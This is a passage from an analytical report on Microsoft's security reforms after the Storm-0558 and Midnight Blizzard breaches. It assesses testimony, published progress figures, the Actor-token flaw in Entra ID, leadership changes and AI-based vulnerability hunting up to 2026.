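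Representative Robert Menendez asked Smith whether Microsoft would publish deadlines. Smith said yes, but that the company would have to work out with CISA how much detail to release, because "everyone in Moscow" could read it too. That concern is reasonable for the details of an unfinished defence, but less convincing for goals such as longer log retention or faster public corrections, where a deadline would have told an attacker very little.

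Microsoft partly adopted the Board's suggestion about new features. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, a memo to staff that Microsoft made public, Nadella told employees to "Do security" if they had to choose between security and another priority. He wrote that this would sometimes mean putting security ahead of new features or support for old systems. He left those choices to be made case by case and did not announce a general pause on new features. Gates had given staff a similar instruction in 2002.

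At the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, Smith said that Microsoft had moved people to security work, which might have slowed or stopped other projects. He said he was not aware of any change to revenue projections. The same month as Nadella's memo, Microsoft had announced Recall, a feature that regularly saves images of a user's screen. Security and privacy experts objected, and in June, before release, the company changed it so that users had to turn it on. Smith cited the change as an example of the new culture at work. It is also evidence that Microsoft, despite its new priorities, had not caught the problem before the announcement.

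### How much pay depended on security

Bell had not disclosed how much of the leaders' pay would depend on security. Smith (2024) gave the details in his written testimony, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*. From July 2024, one third of the "individual performance element" of the annual bonus for each of the 16 senior leaders, including Bell, would depend on their security work. A committee of directors would judge that work partly by progress on the Board's recommendations, with advice from an outside assessor. Every employee would also discuss security in their regular reviews.

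Only a third of one part of the bonus depended on security. When Magaziner asked how large that part was, Smith guessed 15 to 20 per cent of the cash portion, and much less counting stock. If he meant all cash pay, roughly 5 to 7 per cent of it would depend on security. Magaziner also pointed out that a company can't easily recover a cash bonus, though a security lapse may come to light only years later, as the failure to retire the 2016 key did.

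Smith told the committee that Nadella had taken personal responsibility for security across the company "rather than delegate" it. Bell still ran the security organisation, but Nadella was now ultimately accountable for the result.

### What Bell and Smith conceded

Bell admitted that Microsoft "must and will do more", and he titled one section of his post "Instilling a security-first culture", which implies that the company did not yet have one. He did not repeat the Board's verdict that the intrusion was preventable or that the culture was inadequate, and he did not apologise. He wrote that the Midnight Blizzard attack and the Board's findings, most of which were about Microsoft's own mistakes, "underscore the severity of the threats facing our company and our customers".

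Smith was more direct in his written testimony. He accepted responsibility for "each and every one of the issues" that the Board had cited and apologised to the people affected. He traced the November reform plan to "shortfalls" that the company had identified after Storm-0558, whereas Bell had cited the growing scale of attacks. Smith's explanation gives customers a better reason to expect the right repairs, because it starts from what failed. Like Bell, he wrote at length about foreign hackers, warning of "constant combat in cyberspace".

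Smith's answers to the committee were less contrite than his written statement. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) describes him as accepting responsibility at times while deflecting criticism. When Representative Bennie Thompson objected that the State Department, not Microsoft, had found the intrusion, Smith replied, "That's the way it should work", arguing that no single organisation can see everything. Thompson answered that the government paid Microsoft to find intruders. Smith also denied that the company had moved away from Gates's security-first culture. He argued that Microsoft had hired so many security specialists that other employees began to leave security to them. Both answers contradict findings he had accepted in writing.

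The May plan was nevertheless considerably better than the November one. Bell did not mention the AI-based defences from the earlier plan. He now promised to remove unused and outdated systems, limit the permissions of every application and user, and bring every tenant up to a security baseline, including those that employees had created themselves. These commitments covered weaknesses that Midnight Blizzard had exploited and the November plan had largely missed. But Bell weakened his November promise to halve the time Microsoft took to fix cloud vulnerabilities, now promising only to "reduce" it, and only for the most serious ones.

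## What the reforms had achieved by 2026

Microsoft released four reports on the Secure Future Initiative between September 2024 and July 2026. Almost all the published figures on the initiative's progress are Microsoft's own, from these reports and related posts.

The best-known figure for the reforms is a measure of effort. Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) put the work at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, when the company had more than 100,000 engineers, program managers and designers. In April 2025, Bell wrote in *Securing our future* (2025) of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. The figure is an estimate, and two Microsoft posts published on the same day in November 2025 differ on it. One, also titled *Securing our future* (2025), gives 35,000, while *Advancing security with Windows and Surface* (2025) gives 34,000.

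When the first report came out, Computer Weekly quoted Bell as saying that increasing protection, removing old systems and finding the remaining ones "conclusively measures our success". Removing an unused system gives attackers one less place to start, but customers also needed to know how hard it still was to break in, which can't be judged from the amount of work Microsoft did.

### The 28 objectives

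By April 2025, according to Microsoft, five of the programme's 28 objectives were nearing completion and 11 had made "significant progress", which CSO Online's *Microsoft SFI update* explains meant at least 66 per cent done. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) again listed five objectives as nearing completion, and 12 as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three as having reached their target, three as nearing completion and 12 as having made significant progress.

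The number of objectives in these upper groups therefore rose from 16 to 18 in fifteen months. If the total was still 28, ten were further behind more than two years after Bell set the goals. The comparison is rough, because Microsoft warns that its objectives may change as new threats appear, and its online summary of the November report lists 29 objectives. In the September 2024 report, Microsoft admitted that in many cases it would never reach 100 per cent, because the amount of work keeps changing. Four months earlier, Bell had put "100%" in 18 of his goals without this warning.

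In an appendix to that first report, Microsoft graded itself on 17 of the Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendations. It marked two "Complete" and 13 "In progress". For the other two, both about notifying victims, it wrote "Eager to collaborate".

One of the two "Complete" grades, for the Board's first recommendation, is hard to defend. The Board called for a public reform plan with specific timelines, but the pages Microsoft cited as evidence describe training, pay and new governance bodies, and contain no timetable for the engineering work.

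### Signing keys and token checks

Microsoft's clearest repair was to its signing keys. By September 2024, in both its public and US government clouds, it had moved the keys that sign access tokens into hardware security modules, for consumer accounts and for Entra ID, its identity system for organisations. Software now created and replaced the keys without human involvement. Microsoft had generated every key then in use in those clouds inside the new system, so an old key like the one from 2016 should no longer have worked. Microsoft did not say how often it replaced the keys, although the Board had suggested doing so monthly.

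The company also restricted access to crash dumps from production systems and set up alerts that page staff when anyone interacts with the signing-key systems. These steps address the suspected route of the signing-key theft and Microsoft's failure to notice the theft.

A hardware module stops a thief from copying a key, but an intruder who controls the signing service might still get it to sign forged tokens. Microsoft therefore began moving the service to confidential virtual machines, which keep data encrypted in memory while programs use it. Microsoft said it had moved the consumer service by April 2025 and about 95 per cent of Entra ID's signing machines by November. Bell wrote in April that these improvements helped to block the routes "that we suspect the actor used", but the theft was still unexplained, so nobody could confirm that the actor had used them.

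Microsoft made less certain progress on the other half of the 2023 failure, the code that accepted the forged tokens. It steadily moved its applications to a standard library for checking tokens, and by November 2025 the library handled more than 94 per cent of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft. Because this is a share of tokens rather than services, an old service that handles very few tokens hardly affects it, even though such a service can expose many customers if it checks tokens badly.

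Bell had also promised stateful checks for all identity tokens. In November 2025 Microsoft reported "high coverage for critical tokens" without giving a number.

### Test systems, sign-in and logs

The weaknesses behind the Midnight Blizzard break-in were easier to count. The table compares earlier and later figures for the main measures, including those in Microsoft's July 2026 summary, *Securing our future*.

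| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Entra ID tokens checked by the standard library** | 73% (September 2024) | 94% (November 2025) |
| **Inactive tenants removed** | 5.75 million (September 2024) | About 6.9 million (November 2025) |
| **Unused applications removed** | 730,000 (May 2024) | 1.4 million (July 2026) |
| **Credentials confined within security boundaries** | About 94% (April 2025) | 98.7% (July 2026) |
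| **Phishing-resistant sign-in** | 92% of staff accounts (April 2025) | 99.97% of user and device pairs (July 2026) |
| **Cloud flaws fixed within the target time** | 73% (April 2025) | 72% (November 2025) |

After Midnight Blizzard entered through a forgotten test tenant, Microsoft removed millions of inactive tenants. It also built a system that gives new test tenants secure settings and a limited lifetime. The removal totals don't show how many neglected tenants and applications remained. The September 2024 report's figure for removed applications, 730,000, was the same one Bell had announced in May.

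The test application's excessive access to corporate mail was a separate problem. By November 2025 Microsoft had completed 78 per cent of a programme to reduce such privileges, which involved moving thousands of applications to narrower permissions. This figure was probably the most relevant to Midnight Blizzard's method, and it was well below the figures for sign-in.

Phishing-resistant sign-in relies on methods such as passkeys, which work only with the genuine site, so users can't give a fake site anything useful. Microsoft's coverage was nearly complete by 2026, although the company had switched from counting accounts to counting pairs of users and devices. A high percentage is reassuring only if the count includes forgotten systems, such as the test account that Midnight Blizzard used.

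Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it kept audit logs for its identity systems for two years and that they covered the whole life of its current signing keys. This was close to what the Board wanted and went considerably further than Bell's wording in May. Other systems took longer. By November 2025, six of seven major categories of security log met the minimum retention standards, and just over 72 per cent of services fully followed the standard format. Microsoft had also kept its 2023 promise to give standard customers more audit logs.

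The reforms were weakest in fixing cloud vulnerabilities. The share fixed within the target time fell by one percentage point between April and November 2025, which Microsoft attributed to a wider programme that covered more vulnerabilities. Bell had promised in November 2023 to halve the repair time, but Microsoft has not disclosed the target, so the share that met it doesn't show whether he succeeded.

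Microsoft began publishing critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers had nothing to fix, as the Board had asked. Between January and November 2025, it listed 53 that required no customer action.

The evidence that Microsoft's culture changed is weaker. More than 99 per cent of full-time employees completed mandatory training, according to the July 2026 summary, and engineers' sentiment about security rose by nine points between February 2024 and November 2025. But the Board had judged that culture largely by the company's decisions, such as stopping key rotation after an outage, and training records and surveys don't show what a manager would do in the same position today. Microsoft's first report addressed this problem more directly. It observed that developers tend to "work-around" security requirements that slow them down, so Microsoft built tools that made the secure way of working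 the easier one.

### What outsiders could see

Security specialists cautiously welcomed the first report. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, called it promising in TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*. The following April, The Stack's *Microsoft's progress one year into its security reset* reported that the company had not faced a serious security incident since the reset. Practical 365's *Practical Protection* said it was difficult to tell from the outside whether the programme was working.

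The quiet period ended in July 2025. Attackers hit SharePoint servers that month, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Patches A Critical Entra ID Vulnerability Discovered by Dutch Hacker*. SharePoint Server is file-sharing software that organisations run on their own machines. The programme's figures cover Microsoft's signing keys and staff accounts, so they don't measure the safety of such products.

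The identity reforms faced a much closer test the same month, when Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a flaw in Entra ID while preparing conference talks. In *One Token to rule them all*, he wrote that he could have used it to take over every Entra ID tenant in the world, except probably those in separate national clouds.

The flaw had two parts. Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on behalf of users when communicating with one another, and an old interface to Entra ID did not properly check which tenant these tokens came from. With a token from his own test tenant, Mollema could pose as anyone in another organisation's tenant, including its most powerful administrators. Customers had no setting that would have stopped him.

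Two years after Exchange Online had accepted a stolen consumer signing key for work accounts, an older Microsoft service was accepting one customer's token for another customer's tenant. In both cases, Microsoft's code failed to enforce a boundary that its customers relied on. An attacker could have exploited the second flaw without stealing a signing key.

Logs were again a problem. Someone using the flaw could have read a tenant's directory of users, groups and settings without leaving a record in that tenant's logs. Changes would usually have appeared in the audit log, but they would have looked like a legitimate administrator's work.

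Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had deployed a fix worldwide by 17 July. It added further restrictions in August and published a vulnerability notice on 4 September. Tom Gallagher of the Microsoft Security Response Center told The Stack that Microsoft had found no evidence of abuse and had sped up existing work to retire the old protocol, as part of the Secure Future Initiative.

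Some evidence supports Gallagher's claim that the work was already under way. A deputy security chief had described the effort six days before Mollema's report, in *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025). According to The Stack, Microsoft had by then dealt with more than 1,000 cases of high-privilege applications. Mollema objected that the company had not disclosed how many services still used Actor tokens.

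Practical 365's *Death by Token* (2025) criticises Microsoft because the flaw survived the whole programme until an outside researcher found it by accident, and because Gallagher did not explain why nobody at Microsoft had noticed it. The article also questions how the company could rule out earlier abuse when nothing logged the use of these tokens. Microsoft may have had internal records that customers lacked, and Mollema refers to its "internal telemetry". But he also wrote that the interface did not log individual requests, so "no evidence of abuse" gives only limited assurance that none occurred.

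The case undermines the use of coverage figures as a measure of safety. Three months before Mollema's report, Microsoft had announced that its standard library checked 90 per cent of Entra ID tokens for its applications, yet a single old interface still put nearly every customer at risk. The case doesn't prove that the reforms failed, however. Microsoft had recognised the danger of the old privileges involved, and it fixed the flaw within three days. As part of the programme, it also pays outside researchers for reports, and they found 180 cloud and AI vulnerabilities at a hacking event it organised.

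### Bell's replacement

Bell stopped leading security on 4 February 2026. Nadella told employees in *Updates in two of our core priorities* that Hayete Gallot would take over as executive vice president for security and that Bell would move to a new role in engineering quality, with both reporting to Nadella. Gallot had been president of customer experience at Google Cloud, after more than 15 years in engineering and sales at Microsoft.

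Nadella presented the change as Bell's choice. He wrote that they had been planning it "for some time" because Bell wanted to stop leading an organisation and work as an individual engineer. He credited Bell with building the security organisation and helping to "rally the company" behind the reforms.

The newsletter Seriously Risky Business read the memo very differently, arguing that Microsoft had taken security seriously only under government pressure, and that this pressure had gone because the Trump administration disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board and showed little interest in strong regulation. It expressed concern that Microsoft now cared more about selling security products than about making its products secure. As evidence, it cited Nadella's praise for Gallot's sales work and his remarks on product adoption and customer growth.

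Nadella's memo was mostly about the security business. He made Gallot's team accountable for its products as part of a new commercial routine, and he set no goal for protecting Microsoft's own systems. But the newsletter overstates its case when it says the memo has no language about the importance of security, since Nadella called security a core priority and the work "mission critical". The commercial side wasn't new either, because Bell had also run a security business worth billions of dollars a year. The memo gives reasonable grounds for concern about Microsoft's priorities, but it can't show that they had changed. It is also the only account of Bell's reasons, and a chief executive would be unlikely to announce a dispute to the whole staff.

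The newsletter's point about outside pressure is stronger. The Board had obtained evidence and a correction from Microsoft that customers could not have obtained themselves. Without the Board, customers depended more on Microsoft's own reports and on researchers like Mollema.

### The programme under Gallot

The reforms continued after Bell left. In July 2026, five months into Gallot's tenure, Microsoft reported that three objectives had reached their target, the first to do so, though much of that work must have begun under Bell.

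The emphasis had shifted towards AI. Microsoft warned in its July summary that attackers could use AI to find weaknesses and combine them faster than people could review code by hand. It had built a system of AI agents to look for such combinations in its own cloud services by examining each service's source code together with its identity settings, network layout and running state. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90 per cent of the system's findings.

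This fits the two breaches better than the AI defences Smith announced in 2023. Microsoft later wrote that the worst failures "rarely come from a single missing control", and both groups had combined several weaknesses. The confirmation rate shows that the system raises few false alarms, but not how many weaknesses it misses.

On 20 August, Microsoft (2026) disclosed another serious flaw, which could have let an unauthorised attacker run code on Entra ID over a network. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Entra ID Flaw that Could Allow Remote Code Execution*, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers without customers having to do anything.

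*A Perfect 10 Vulnerability, a Fast Fix, and a Bigger Lesson* (Bennett, 2026) reported that Microsoft first listed the flaw as one attackers had already exploited, then corrected the notice the next day to say they had not. The company had taken six months to correct its account of the Storm-0558 key theft. An error in a notice is much easier to correct than a mistaken theory about a theft, but the Board had asked for this kind of quick correction.

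*Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, 2026), a September investigation for the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, reported that Microsoft's leaders believed the overhaul was producing results. The July figures support them on sign-in and the removal of old applications. None of the headline figures measures how often intruders still got in or how long Microsoft took to notice them.
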